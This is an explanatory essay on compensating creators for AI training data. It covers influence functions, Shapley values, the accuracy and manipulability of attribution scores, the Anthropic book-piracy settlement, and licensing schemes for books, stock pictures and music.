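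The direct way to measure a work's contribution is to train a second model without it. For the 28,000 pieces of music in one of Deng and colleagues' datasets, that would take 28,000 extra training runs, and another 28,000 for the next version of the model. Language models train on billions of passages, and one run is already expensive. Researchers do retrain small models many times to check methods that need less computation. *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (Cheng, Bae and colleagues, 2024) mentions one project that trained more than 100,000 networks on different parts of a dataset.

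### Estimating the effect without retraining

Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate, without retraining the model, the effect of leaving a work out of the training data. Training on a work changes the model's weights. The method estimates how the weights would differ without that work, and whether that difference would make the output less likely.

1. For each weight, the program calculates how the model's "loss" on the output would change if the weight were slightly higher. The loss is the negative logarithm of the output's probability, so a higher loss means a less likely output. The results form a list with one number per weight, called the gradient of the output, or g(output).
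2. The program makes the same kind of list for the training work, g(work).
3. It then adjusts g(work) for how firmly the rest of the training data holds each weight in place. This information is in the Hessian, H, a table of how the slopes of the average training loss change as the weights change. Multiplying g(work) by the inverse of that table, H⁻¹, gives the direction and relative size of the shift in the weights if the work were missing.
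4. Finally, it multiplies that shift by g(output), weight by weight, and adds up the results.

In symbols:

influence ≈ g(output)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(work)

The raised T means that the program multiplies the two lists item by item and adds the products. For example, a model with two weights might have g(work) = (2, 1), g(output) = (3, −1), and an H with 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The third step divides 2 by 4 and 1 by 1, which gives (0.5, 1). The influence is 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 = 0.5, which is positive, so the output would be less likely without the work. Skipping the third step would give 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5, ten times as much.

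H has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with a billion weights it would have a billion billion entries, which is too many to work with directly. To get around this, TRAK and LoGra compress the gradients into much shorter lists, while EK-FAC approximates H with smaller tables that a computer can invert.

The developer must still calculate a gradient for every training passage. In 2024 Cheng and colleagues estimated that this would take about as much computation as the model's original training. Storing 16,384 numbers for each of 60 billion passages would take about a petabyte, which a large AI company could afford. *LoRIF* (2026) has since reduced the storage needed and demonstrated reusable influence scores for a model with 70 billion weights. Its scores covered 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, a tiny fraction of such a model's total training data.

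The formula also depends on assumptions that usually don't hold for language models. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that it assumes training ended at a true minimum of the loss, where no small change to the weights would lower it. Developers usually stop before that. The standard fixes make the formula usable but change what it estimates. The formula also scores works one at a time, so it can miss what a group contributes together, as with the ten people pushing a car that needs only eight.

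### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, gives credit even to contributors whose work overlaps. A contributor's Shapley value is the average amount they add when contributors join one at a time, taken over every possible order of joining.

Suppose a model trained on A's work alone is worth 6, one trained on B's work alone is worth 4, and one trained on both is worth 8.

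| Order of joining | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 6 | 2 |
| B, then A | 4 | 4 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 5 | 3 |

A receives 5 and B receives 3, which add up to the full 8. Removing one contributor at a time would credit A with 4 and B with 2, leaving 2 uncredited.

The result is only as reliable as the models used to calculate it. Training involves chance, because the weights start at random values and the program shuffles the data. If chance raises the value of A's model from 6 to 7, A receives 5.5 and B receives 2.5, so B loses a sixth of its payment because of random variation in a model trained without B's work.

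The number of combinations also doubles with each new contributor. Two contributors have four combinations, including the empty one, ten have 1,024, and thirty have more than a billion. An exact calculation needs a trained model for each combination.

*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposes using Shapley values to set royalties. The value of a group of copyright owners is the logarithm of the probability that a model trained on the group's data would produce the output. Each owner's share of the royalty is its Shapley value divided by the total for all owners, with negative values counted as zero.

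They tested the idea with only four or five owners in each experiment. For art, they trained an image model on the WikiArt collection without Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, then fine-tuned it on different combinations of the four. They did the same with the logos of four brands. For text, they trained a language model with 410 million weights on general web pages and treated five collections, including Wikipedia and two sets of medical papers, as the owners.

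The shares mostly matched what a person would expect. The painter whose style a picture imitated received the largest share. For a medical abstract, the collection of medical abstracts scored highest, and a collection of European Parliament proceedings, much of it not in English, scored below zero.

When Wang and colleagues prompted the image model for work unconnected with any of the four painters, the four received nearly equal shares. The researchers see this as evidence that the method doesn't favour anyone unfairly. But the shares always add up to one, so unless the company also reduced the total royalty for such pictures, the four painters would divide the full amount even though their work had almost no influence on the picture.

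The paper presents the Shapley royalty as a concept and leaves its computational demands to later research. According to the paper, the method should work best with "a handful of owners", because small sources would earn little and their shares would be noisy. The method could suit a few record labels, but hardly millions of individual authors.

### A Content ID for generated music

YouTube's Content ID system recognises copyrighted music in uploaded videos and can send the videos' revenue to the music's owner. Deng and colleagues propose an equivalent for AI music, called Generative Content ID. An AI music company would pool its revenue and estimate how much each training song influenced each generated track. A song's owner would earn more if the song had more influence on a track, and if people played or licensed that track more often.

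The researchers tested whether influence methods were accurate enough on two models that write music as notes, not as recorded sound. One was trained on 5,000 excerpts from piano performances, most of them classical, and the other on 28,000 pieces containing the melodies and chords of pop songs. The researchers retrained each model without various random groups of pieces and measured how much less likely the music it had generated became. They then checked whether the influence scores put the groups in the same order, using a rank correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

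| Method | Piano model | Pop model |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| TRAK | 0.301 | 0.366 |
| LoGra | 0.354 | 0.410 |
| Similarity (three measures) | not reported | 0.014 to 0.068 |

The best result, 0.410, is well above chance but far from precise. If the scores and the true effects both roughly follow a bell curve, a method with that correlation puts two groups of songs in the right order about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

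Even with perfect scores, how much each creator earned would depend on the payment rule. Deng and colleagues simulated several rules using the same scores. When only the most influential piece earned money from each generated track, the top 1 per cent of training pieces received 59.6 per cent of the money. When the 500 most influential pieces shared equally, the top 1 per cent received 2.6 per cent. Giving more to the higher-ranked of those 500 raised the top 1 per cent's share to 10.8 per cent. Creators and companies would have to negotiate the rule, just as television writers negotiated the division between story and teleplay.

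### Why resemblance is not influence

Looking for training works that resemble the output takes much less computation. Software converts each work into a list of numbers that describes its sound, appearance or wording, and then finds the works whose lists are closest to the output's. People can also understand the result by looking or listening.

However, an output can resemble a work that had no effect on it. A generated twelve-bar blues sounds like thousands of recordings. The developer never used some of them, and leaving any one of the others out of the training data might not change the output. A song can also influence an output that doesn't sound like it, for example if the model learned from it something general, such as how a bridge leads back to a chorus.

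In the last row of the table, the correlations between similarity and the true effects are close to zero. Using human listeners did not solve the problem, because their similarity ratings broadly agreed with the software's in a study with 20 generated pieces. Some training pieces that sounded similar to a generated track had strongly negative influence, meaning the model would have been more likely to produce the track without them.

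The researchers also tested what similarity missed beyond the few most influential pieces. They removed pieces that had high influence scores but did not sound like the generated piece, and the model became noticeably less likely to produce it. A royalty based on resemblance would pay the composers of those pieces little or nothing. Balan and colleagues make the same objection to visual matching.

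There is still an argument for paying by resemblance. A generated song that sounds like a particular singer may take work from that singer, however little the model learned from the singer's recordings. If the payment is meant to compensate for lost work, resemblance may be a better basis for it than influence. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests giving all writers in the training data a share of a licence fee, with small extra payments when an output closely resembles a rare creative element of someone's work. Most writers would then never need an influence score.

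### When a fixed fee is better than a noisy royalty

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, ask how accurate the scores must be before creators should want royalties based on them. In their model, an AI music company pays each creator a fixed fee plus a royalty:

payment = fixed fee + royalty rate × measured contribution × revenue

Creators in the model dislike unpredictable income. A royalty that follows their true contribution may be worth the risk, but one that mostly follows measurement error makes their income less predictable without rewarding their contribution. The recommended royalty rate is the "informativeness" of the score that measures contribution, divided by the creator's risk aversion and limited to between 0 and 1. Informativeness is how much the true contribution rises, on average, when the score rises by one unit. It equals the covariance of the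 score and the true contribution divided by the variance of the score.

With a risk aversion of 2, a perfectly informative score would give a royalty rate of 50 per cent of the revenue attributed to the creator. If informativeness were only 0.05, the rate would be 2.5 per cent, and nearly all the payment would come from the fixed fee.

This recommendation assumes that someone wants creators' pay to depend on their contribution. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their model, a company interested only in its own profit would choose a pure fixed fee however accurate the scores were, because with a royalty it would have to pay creators extra for taking on the risk. More accurate scores alone would therefore not lead such a company to offer royalties, so creators or regulators would have to insist on them.

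The model scores catalogues rather than songs because the contract is with an artist or label, and they usually license their whole catalogue together. A catalogue's influence is also easier to measure than a song's. In the experiments, the effect of removing a catalogue varied more across outputs when the catalogue was large, which gives a method more variation to detect.

The researchers fine-tuned Stable Audio Open, an audio-generation model, on 475 tracks by 22 artists. They then trained 22 more versions, each without one artist's catalogue, to measure the true effect of removing each artist on 200 generated outputs. They compared these effects with estimates from two influence methods, EK-FAC and D-TRAK.

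| Result | EK-FAC | D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the true effects | 0.050 | 0.054 |
| Average linear correlation with the true effects | 0.188 | 0.177 |
| Median size of the scale factor between true effect and score | 7,966 | 5.25 |
| Artists whose scores tended to move in the wrong direction | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Artists who cleared the threshold for royalties | 0 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

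The two methods look interchangeable when judged by rank correlation, although neither ranks artists well. But their scores differ in scale by a factor of about 1,500. The company can't correct the scores by dividing each one by the total, because that would work only if every artist's score were too large by the same factor. The factor varied between artists, and some scores fell when the artist's true contribution rose.

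A second experiment used 100 pop artists and the same kind of note-writing model that Deng and colleagues used. No artist cleared the threshold with LoGra or TRAK. This result is compatible with LoGra's correlation of 0.410, because that test measured how well the scores predicted the effect of removing random groups of songs. Dividing a royalty requires telling one artist from another, which seems considerably harder.

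Zhang and colleagues estimate that the signal-to-noise ratio would have to improve 25- to 40-fold to close half the gap between current and perfect attribution. Their audio experiment was small, and the results for most individual artists were so uncertain that there may be no relationship. Attribution might work better for larger catalogues, but for now the evidence favours fixed fees for nearly every artist they measured.

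### Accuracy in language models

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on text. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words), then retrained them without the sentences that supported a particular fact or point of grammar. If the second model failed a question that the first had answered correctly, the first had presumably learned the answer from the removed sentences. The researchers then checked how many of those sentences were among the ten that each influence method ranked highest.

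The results varied widely. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the top ten were of the right kind. For reflexives such as "himself", the best influence method reached 30 per cent, although BM25, a simple program that matches words, found them perfectly. For facts, the influence methods reached at most 35 per cent on one collection of texts and 26 per cent on Wikipedia.

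In the Wikipedia test, 66 per cent of one method's top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two things connected by the fact in question. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, such a sentence might mention Paris but not France. Some of these sentences may have helped, since a model can learn that "Paris" is a likely answer to many questions. But 22 per cent were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." A royalty scheme that used this method could therefore pay newspapers for their datelines. The researchers attribute the fragments' high ranking to an adjustment that gives very short texts more weight.

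Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such errors could lead to unfair compensation. They trained each model only once, and results for much larger models may differ. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25 beats influence-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data.

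### Different training runs, different scores

Training twice on identical data produces two different models. *f-INE* (2025) shows that influence scores for the same example can change considerably with the random starting point and the order of the data. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore propose measuring how a work changes the range of models that training could produce.

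The parties to a contract would have to choose between these definitions. Customers pay to use one particular model, so an author might reasonably ask for a share based on that model, but part of the payment would then depend on luck. Averaging over many possible models would be fairer to authors whose work is equally useful, but it would pay them partly for models that nobody trained or sold.

*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) compared the variation due to chance between training runs on the same data with the variation caused by using different parts of the data. The ratio of the first to the second was 0.39 for GPT-2, a small language model, and 0.19 for another language model trained on a question-answering task. For an image classifier it was 3.43, so chance caused more than three times as much variation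 as the choice of data.

### How payees and companies could manipulate the scores

When payment depends on a score, people have a reason to raise it. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that proposed the Shapley royalty, studied data providers who slightly alter their work before supplying it. The simulated company paid a fixed amount for the training examples that most influenced each output.

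One of their attacks exploits the tendency of unusual examples to receive high influence scores. Statisticians first used influence functions partly to find outliers. The attacker queries an earlier version of the company's model and alters each item until the model predicts it poorly. In pictures, the changes can be too small for a person to notice. This raised the attacker's payment to between 185 and 643 per cent of what it would have been. A second attack trains imitation models and adjusts the data to score well on them, which raised payments to between 200 and 456 per cent. If the total paid out is fixed, the extra money comes out of honest creators' payments.

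Zhang and colleagues point out that creators who report their own scores could also make them look steadier without changing the average, and so collect a premium for low risk. They prove that no contract of the kind they study can prevent this, so someone other than the creator should calculate the scores.

The AI company shouldn't have complete control either. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) shows that a company could reduce what it owes through its ordinary work on a model, without touching the authors' files or knowing which attribution method an independent auditor uses. Influence scores depend on gradients, and a passage the model has learned well has a small gradient, so further training on an author's books can lower that author's score. Making the model partly forget books the company owes nothing for raises the scores of those books.

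The researchers trained a small language model on 20 out-of-copyright books, treating 15 as royalty-earning and five as free. Before they manipulated the model, the royalty-earning books received 72 cents of each dollar. Extra training on those books reduced their share by 9.1 per cent when influence was estimated with TRAK and 6.9 per cent with LoGra. Combining the extra training with the strongest forgetting reduced the share by 62.5 per cent with TRAK and 16.7 per cent with LoGra.

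After the manipulation, an AI judge could more easily recognise which book the model's output resembled, so the model had kept the authors' styles. But the model's accuracy at predicting the next token in unseen passages from their books fell from 68 to 48 per cent. A company selling a general-purpose model would probably not accept such a large drop in accuracy to save on royalties. The milder version is more worrying because a developer might do extra training on valuable books anyway, and an auditor couldn't easily show that it had done so to cut payments.

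### Would the errors average out?

Supporters of attribution can reply that royalties don't have to be right for every output. An author cares about the annual total, and small errors in both directions might cancel out. Wang and colleagues take this view in their Shapley proposal, where they argue that a company could estimate total payments from a small sample of its transactions. Some of Hollywood's formulas are rough too. One rule divides some comedy-variety residuals according to salary.

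The argument works for errors that are independent. Suppose the score for one novel is typically wrong by 100 per cent on each output, in a random direction. Over 10,000 outputs, the error in the average would shrink to about 1 per cent.

Many of the errors are not independent, though. Vary and colleagues point out that all the outputs they test share one training run, so the noise from that run is correlated across them. In the Shapley example, B lost money because the model trained on A's work turned out well by chance. If the company used that model to calculate royalties for a million outputs, B could lose money on most of them.

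Averaging over several training runs would reduce the noise, but each run costs money. Four runs would reduce GPT-2's ratio from 0.39 to about 0.1, while the image classifier would need about 35 runs to get that low. Those ratios are also for changing a substantial part of the data. A single novel has a much smaller effect, so separating it from the noise would take many more runs.

Another option is to group works by source. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) tried this with models that make predictions from tables of data. Grouping made scores consistently but modestly more stable across training runs, raising the stability of influence scores from 0.85 to 0.91 and of TRAK scores from 0.78 to 0.84. The paper also notes that two methods can each give stable results and still disagree, because they define influence differently.

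Systematic errors don't cancel. A method that overvalues very short texts will do so on every output, and a payee who has made a picture look unusual to the model will benefit each time. Including more outputs would make the total more precise but wouldn't correct these errors.

A method that is right on average can still underpay individual creators. If two novelists are each due $100 and the method pays one $150 and the other $50, the average is right, but one of them has lost half the money. A record label with 10,000 songs can expect some of its errors to cancel, but a novelist with one book can't. The reply that errors average out is therefore much stronger for large catalogues, or for a body that represents many authors and divides the money by some other rule.

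Rough formulas are easier to accept when people can check them. A television writer can look up the percentage for a fifth run and calculate the payment. To check an influence score, an auditor would need the model's weights, the training data and the exact method, including its random settings. Even then, reproducing the score would show only that the company had followed the method, not that the work had contributed that much to the output.

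## What creators have been paid for training so far

Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay book authors and publishers $1.5 billion. Every book on an agreed list earns the same amount, about $3,000, regardless of how much it influenced a model. Publishers that license books for a flat fee also don't measure influence, and neither do picture agencies that share licence income among photographers. A few music licences include attempts to measure it.

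### What Anthropic is paying for

Anthropic's settlement money covers claims over pirated copies of books, not training. William Alsup, the federal judge who heard the case, ruled in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025) that training Claude on the authors' books was fair use, as was scanning books that Anthropic had bought, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. The parties settled the claims over those copies before a jury could decide damages.

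The ruling also weakens the case for continuing payments. The judge declined to count the lost chance to sell training licences as harm to the authors, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*. On that view, a company that owns a lawful copy of a book can train on it without paying more. But the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* notes that the decision on training binds only the three authors who sued, because the judge let them represent other authors only on the piracy claims.

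A book therefore qualified if Anthropic had downloaded it from either of two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, whether or not the company then trained a model on it. Anthropic has stated that no part of either collection was in the training data of any language model it released commercially. According to the 2025 ruling, the company trained models on portions of both. Both can be true if those models were never released commercially. An author whose novel Anthropic bought second-hand, scanned and used to train Claude gets nothing from the settlement unless the company had also pirated the book.

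The sum reflects the law on piracy, too. An owner who registered a book in time can seek statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of financial loss. The usual minimum is $750 a work and the maximum for deliberate infringement is $150,000, so the range for the 482,460 books on the list is about $362 million to $72 billion. The settlement pays about four times the minimum. The calculation doesn't depend on how many people use Claude, so the authors' payment would be the same if Anthropic's revenue doubled.

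Anthropic did not buy a licence either. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), authors gave up only claims about the company's copying up to 25 August 2025. They can still sue over Claude's outputs or over anything Anthropic has done since. Anthropic must destroy its pirated files. Some objectors wanted more, including a licensing scheme and a requirement that Claude's outputs name their sources, but the court said these requests went beyond what the settlement could provide.

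### From seven million files to 482,460 books

Anthropic pirated more than seven million files, but the number of books eligible for its copyright settlement is less than 7 per cent of that. *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), from Writer Beware, a site that warns authors about bad deals, explains that the settlement excluded foreign works and works without an American copyright registration, which together made up the vast majority of the pirated material.

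To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or ASIN, the product numbers that publishers and Amazon use. Its owner also had to have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. These conditions made the books much easier to identify, because the lawyers could match registrations to the catalogues of titles, authors and ISBNs that Anthropic had downloaded with each pirate collection.

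The list also includes each work only once, identified by its registration number. Anthropic had five pirated copies of Andrea Bartz's novel *The Herd*, but the novel earns one payment.

The conditions excluded some authors because their publishers had neglected to register the copyright, which is often the publisher's job. According to the Guild, Macmillan has offered to cover the losses of authors whose books it failed to register.

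To find the owners, the settlement administrator, JND, collected addresses from writers' organisations, more than 170 publishers, the Copyright Office, Amazon and web searches. According to the court, JND's notices reached possible owners of 99.5 per cent of the listed books, and by April 2026 owners had claimed 440,490 of them, or 91.3 per cent. Owners who neither claimed nor opted out in time gave up their piracy claims and will receive nothing.

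That is a much better result than Hollywood's unclaimed residuals would suggest, but it came from books that already had product numbers and registrations. JND estimated its expenses at about $15 million, or $34 for each claimed book. That is a small share of a $3,000 payment, but a scheme that paid $10 a year for each work could not spend nearly as much on finding payees.

### Who gets the $3,000

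The fund pays the same amount for every claimed book, and the book's owners divide it. An author receives the whole payment if they own all the rights, either because the book was self-published or because the publisher's rights have ended. For other trade and university press books, the author's side and the publisher each get half by default. Co-authors share the author's half. Either side can ask for a different split if the contract supports it.

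Textbooks have no default split, and their authors have had the most trouble. *In Letter to the Court, Textbook Authors Complain of Unfair Process* (Albanese, 2026) reports that many educational publishers have claimed 85 to 95 per cent of the payment. The Textbook and Academic Authors Association, which made the complaint, says that educational authors make up roughly a quarter of everyone in the settlement. Its director, Kim Pawlak, told the court that the contracts often exceed 20 pages and do not mention AI training or class settlements, and that a lawyer would probably cost an author more than the claim is worth.

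If an author and a publisher cannot agree on how to split the money, they can go to a "special master", a neutral, court-appointed decision-maker whose rulings nobody can appeal. Publishers have an advantage here because a publisher with thousands of disputed books can pay a lawyer to prepare one argument for all of them, while each author has to make a separate case. A union negotiating residuals avoids this problem by agreeing on the split before anyone owes money, as the Writers Guild does for story and teleplay credits.

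The first payments, of $2,203.56 a book, went out in the week of 23 November 2026. They cover about 70 per cent of the total for each book, the same share of the fund as the $1.05 billion that Anthropic was due to have paid in by September. The last $450 million is due within 30 days of the company's stock market listing, which took place in November. Payments for disputed books are on hold.

The first instalment implies a full payment of about $3,150 per book. An author with the default split would receive about $1,575, and a textbook author whose publisher kept 90 per cent would receive $315. The full payment is slightly more than $1.5 billion divided by the number of listed books, even though legal and administrative costs are deducted first. One reason is that the money for unclaimed books goes to the claimed ones. Another is that the court cut the lawyers' fee to about $101.56 million,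 according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). The lawyers had asked for $187.5 million, so the reduction adds about $195 per claimed book.

Publishers with long lists have received large sums. On 7 December Bloomsbury announced a first payment of £7.2 million ($9.3 million) from the Anthropic settlement, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomsbury Reports £7.2 Million First Receipt From Anthropic Settlement* (2026). If Bloomsbury's share was half of the first instalment on each book, the payment covered about 8,400 titles.

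### What an author can check

The Anthropic settlement gives claimants more information about their payments than most actors get with a residual cheque. Anyone can search the list of eligible books. The administrator also sent each claimant a notice showing who else had claimed a share of the same book and what percentage they wanted. Before the first payments, claimants could review the division on the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website and had until 20 November to dispute it.

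The process has still confused people. In *Anthropic Settlement*, Powers (2026) writes that the administrator listed seven of her books as disputed in October, although she and her publisher had both reported that they agreed. She had no way to see why.

Authors cannot use any of this to find out which books trained Claude. During the lawsuit, Anthropic gave the authors' lawyers a spreadsheet showing the mixture of data used to train various models, then took it back in April 2025. The two sides were still arguing over it when Alsup ruled, and the settlement did not depend on this record. Anthropic also admitted that it had copied each selected book so many times during training that even estimating the number would be impractical, which is another reason not to pay authors each time a book is used in training.

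A settlement like this would be hard to turn into a regular payment. The authors had leverage because Anthropic had downloaded pirated books and faced enormous damages. A developer that buys one copy of each book avoids that risk, and under Alsup's reasoning it owes authors nothing beyond the purchase price.

### Flat fees for books

In spring 2024, before it started buying printed books, Anthropic asked major publishers about licensing their books for training, but it let the conversations lapse. According to the 2025 ruling, another large technology company soon reached such a deal with a major publisher.

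In November 2024, HarperCollins announced a deal allowing an AI company to train its models on selected non-fiction books from its backlist, meaning its older titles. HarperCollins did not name the company, but an anonymous source told Bloomberg it was Microsoft (Publishers Weekly, 2024). The company offered $5,000 per book for three years of use, split equally between the author and publisher. The author's $2,500 does not count towards paying off an advance, so authors receive it in cash even if their books never sold well.

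The payment depends on the author's consent. The Authors Guild's *HarperCollins AI Licensing Deal* explains that ordinary trade contracts let a publisher publish a book and excerpts from it, and leave all other rights with the author. HarperCollins accepted that the rights authors keep include training, and wrote to thousands of them for permission. Some academic presses have instead licensed their authors' books under existing contracts.

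Book authors are therefore in a stronger position than screenwriters and actors, whose unions may hear of a training licence only after the studio has granted it.

The Guild supported licensing but objected to how the money was split. It argued that a publisher acting as a middleman should keep only about what an agent would charge, plus payment for extra work such as preparing files. If that came to 20 per cent, the author would receive $4,000 instead of $2,500.

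The author can check this payment easily, because it is a fixed sum for a book named in a signed agreement. The author doesn't need the AI company's records, since the company owes the fee whether it uses the book in ten models or none. Fortune (2024) describes an offer letter that set the period at "up to three years". Over three years, $2,500 comes to about $833 a year.

A three-year fee resembles the cycles in advertising contracts, in which an advertiser must take the advertisement off the air or pay again when a cycle ends. But if the three-year limit covers only training, an AI developer could finish training in the last month of the licence and sell the model for another four years without paying again. To prevent this, the contract would also need to limit the sale of the model.

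Under the deal, the AI company's system may reproduce no more than 200 consecutive words or 5 per cent of a book's text, and the company promised not to collect text from pirate sites. Authors can test the output limit by asking the system for passages from their books, though a few failed attempts to get longer passages would not prove that the limit always holds. They have no similar way to test the promise about pirate sites.

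HarperCollins treated the arrangement as a one-off and did not try to establish a general right to license books for AI. Authors who accepted have no guarantee that anyone will license their books again when the three years end. By contrast, a residuals contract sets the rate for a sixth run before the first broadcast.

### Contributor funds at picture agencies

Stock picture agencies hold millions of photographs and illustrations, and pay contributors a share each time a customer licenses one. Negotiating a separate training fee with each contributor, as HarperCollins did with authors, would usually cost more than the fee itself. Shutterstock instead set up a Contributor Fund in 2022 to share its AI income with contributors, and Adobe pays contributors whose pictures it used to train Firefly, its image generator.

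When Shutterstock licenses a collection of pictures to an AI developer, it pays each contributor based on their share of the collection. Suppose an agency licenses 100 million pictures for $20 million and puts a quarter of the money into a fund for contributors. Each picture earns 5 cents, so a photographer with 2,000 pictures in the collection receives $100. If the agency licenses the same collection to a second developer on the same terms, the photographer receives another $100.

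When an agency sells pictures for AI training and shares the revenue with contributors, the arrangement is probably the closest equivalent in AI training to a revenue-based residual. Each payment is triggered by a sale with a date, a buyer and a price. The agency knows which pictures it supplied and can pay contributors through their existing accounts. Nobody needs to count what the customer does afterwards, as is also the case when a television series moves to a streaming service.

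The share measures how much material someone supplied, not how that material affected the model or any particular output, so the agency can calculate it before training begins. The only photograph of a rare orchid earns the same 5 cents as the nine-hundredth photograph of one sunset. Contributors could increase their share by uploading many similar pictures, unless the agency rejects them.

An agency can reduce this problem by taking sales into account. Adobe's first Firefly bonus, in September 2023, depended both on how many approved pictures a contributor had supplied and on how often customers had licensed them over a year. Suppose a fund has only two contributors. One has supplied 1,000 pictures and sold 100 licences, and the other has supplied 100 pictures and sold 1,000 licences. The first would receive 91 per cent of the money if it were divided by pictures alone, but half if pictures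 and licences counted equally.

Sales show what customers wanted to publish, which may differ from what is useful for training a model. A dull photograph of a spanner with an accurate description could help even if nobody licensed it. But sales are at least independent evidence of quality, and contributors can look up their own.

Contributors cannot check the whole payment from their own accounts, though, because they also need to know the size of the fund, the total number of pictures in the collection and which of their pictures were in it. An outside auditor could confirm all three from the agency's catalogue and invoices, without access to the model. That would be far simpler than checking an influence score.

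Adobe trained Firefly itself, so there is no outside buyer's price to settle how much it should share with contributors. The same problem arose with Netflix's *Bird Box*, but there the writers could go to an arbitrator. Adobe sets the size of its bonus itself, which gives contributors much less basis for disputing the amount.

### Music licences that pay by estimated influence

STIM, the society that collects royalties for Swedish songwriters, launched a licence for AI training in September 2025. Under the licence, an AI music company pays when it trains a model and then shares revenue from the finished service. Sureel supplies the software that estimates which songs influenced an output. SoundVerse, which makes AI music tools, pays musicians in a similar way.

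STIM's licence provides for a payment at training and a share of later revenue. The training payment requires only a list of the songs used, and the society could divide it by any rule its members accept. The revenue share depends on outputs, and dividing it by influence introduces the errors that researchers have found in influence scores. A songwriter could easily confirm that a song was on the list but would have difficulty confirming that its influence score was right.

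Warner Music, one of the three largest record companies, has since reportedly bought Sureel. If so, a company that owns songs also owns the tool used to determine how much those songs earn relative to others. Zhang and colleagues' objection to creators reporting their own scores applies equally to a record company.

Warner could benefit without falsifying anything, because whoever runs the system may also choose the payment rule. In Deng and colleagues' simulations, that choice greatly changed how much the top pieces earned, even when the scores were identical. An owner could reasonably prefer the rule that suits its own catalogue and defend it in good faith.

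Television dealt with a similar conflict by using ratings from Nielsen, which neither broadcasters nor advertisers control. If Warner owns Sureel, songwriters outside Warner would need an auditor who can recalculate a sample of scores and see how the payment rule treats different catalogues. The two sides could choose the auditor together, as they do for the streaming bonus. But songwriters would need more than a yes or no from the auditor, because their payments depend on the size of each score.

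### How sharing AI revenue can cost creators their sales

*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform that sells creators' work alongside pictures from an AI trained on that work, as Shutterstock and Adobe Stock do. The platform shares AI revenue with creators under a rule inspired by Shutterstock's fund. The paper finds that sharing raises creators' incomes but can lead the platform to stop selling some creators' work.

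An invented market shows how their formulas work. It has 1,000 customers, who each buy at most one picture, and two photographers, who sell through the platform and receive 60 per cent of the price. A photograph that fits a customer's taste perfectly is worth $8 to that customer if it is by the stronger photographer and $6 if it is by the weaker one. The further it is from the customer's taste, the less it is worth. After training on both photographers' work, the AI can match any customer's taste exactly, but its pictures are of average quality, so everyone values them at $7. Staying on the platform costs the stronger photographer $400 and the weaker one $300.

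| | Before AI | AI revenue not shared | 60% of AI revenue shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a photograph | $3.50 | $5.00 | $7.50 |
| Price of an AI picture | none sold | $7.00 | $7.00 |
| Weaker photographer's sales | 250 | 100 | 0 |
| Stronger photographer's sales | 450 | 300 | 50 |
| AI sales | 0 | 600 | 950 |
| Weaker photographer's income | $525 | $300 | $1,995 |
| Stronger photographer's income | $945 | $900 | $2,220 |
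| Platform's income | $980 | $5,000 | $2,810 |

When the platform does not share AI revenue, it keeps all $7 from an AI picture but only $2 from a $5 photograph, so it would like most customers to choose AI. But if the weaker photographer's sales brought in less than $300, she would leave and take her pictures out of the training data, which would make the AI worse. The platform therefore prices photographs at $5, the highest price at which she just covers her costs.

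With sharing, the platform no longer needs to protect her sales to keep her training data. Her half of the creators' share comes to $1,995, so she stays even if nobody buys her photographs. The platform therefore raises the price of photographs to $7.50, which is more than hers are worth to any customer. She loses her customers even though the quality and price of AI pictures do not change.

Both photographers earn much more and the platform earns less, so in this example it would not share the revenue voluntarily. Customers also lose, because the platform has raised the price of photographs and charges the full $7 that an AI picture is worth to them. The value they receive beyond what they pay falls from $500 to $12.50.

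Improvements in AI widen the gap. Without sharing, the platform charges more for AI pictures as the AI improves, while the price and sales of photographs stay the same. With sharing, it also keeps raising the price of photographs. In the example, once AI pictures are worth $8, the stronger photographer sells no photographs either. Both photographers still supply training data and earn more as the AI improves.

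The result depends heavily on creators' threat to leave the platform. Luo and colleagues assume that a departing creator takes her training data away, as when a licence expires or she stops adding new work. They also assume that the platform's AI could not earn anything without creators' pictures. If the platform could keep selling a model that had already learned from her work, it would lose much less if she left. It would then have little reason to protect her sales even if it paid her no share, so the payment would not be what displaced her.

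The number of creators matters for the same reason. The model has only two, and losing either does serious damage. An agency with millions of contributors would lose little if one left. The threat to leave would be credible only if many left together, as in a union strike. Without such collective action, creators on a large platform might lose their sales to AI whether or not they received a share of its revenue, and any share would be their only remaining income.

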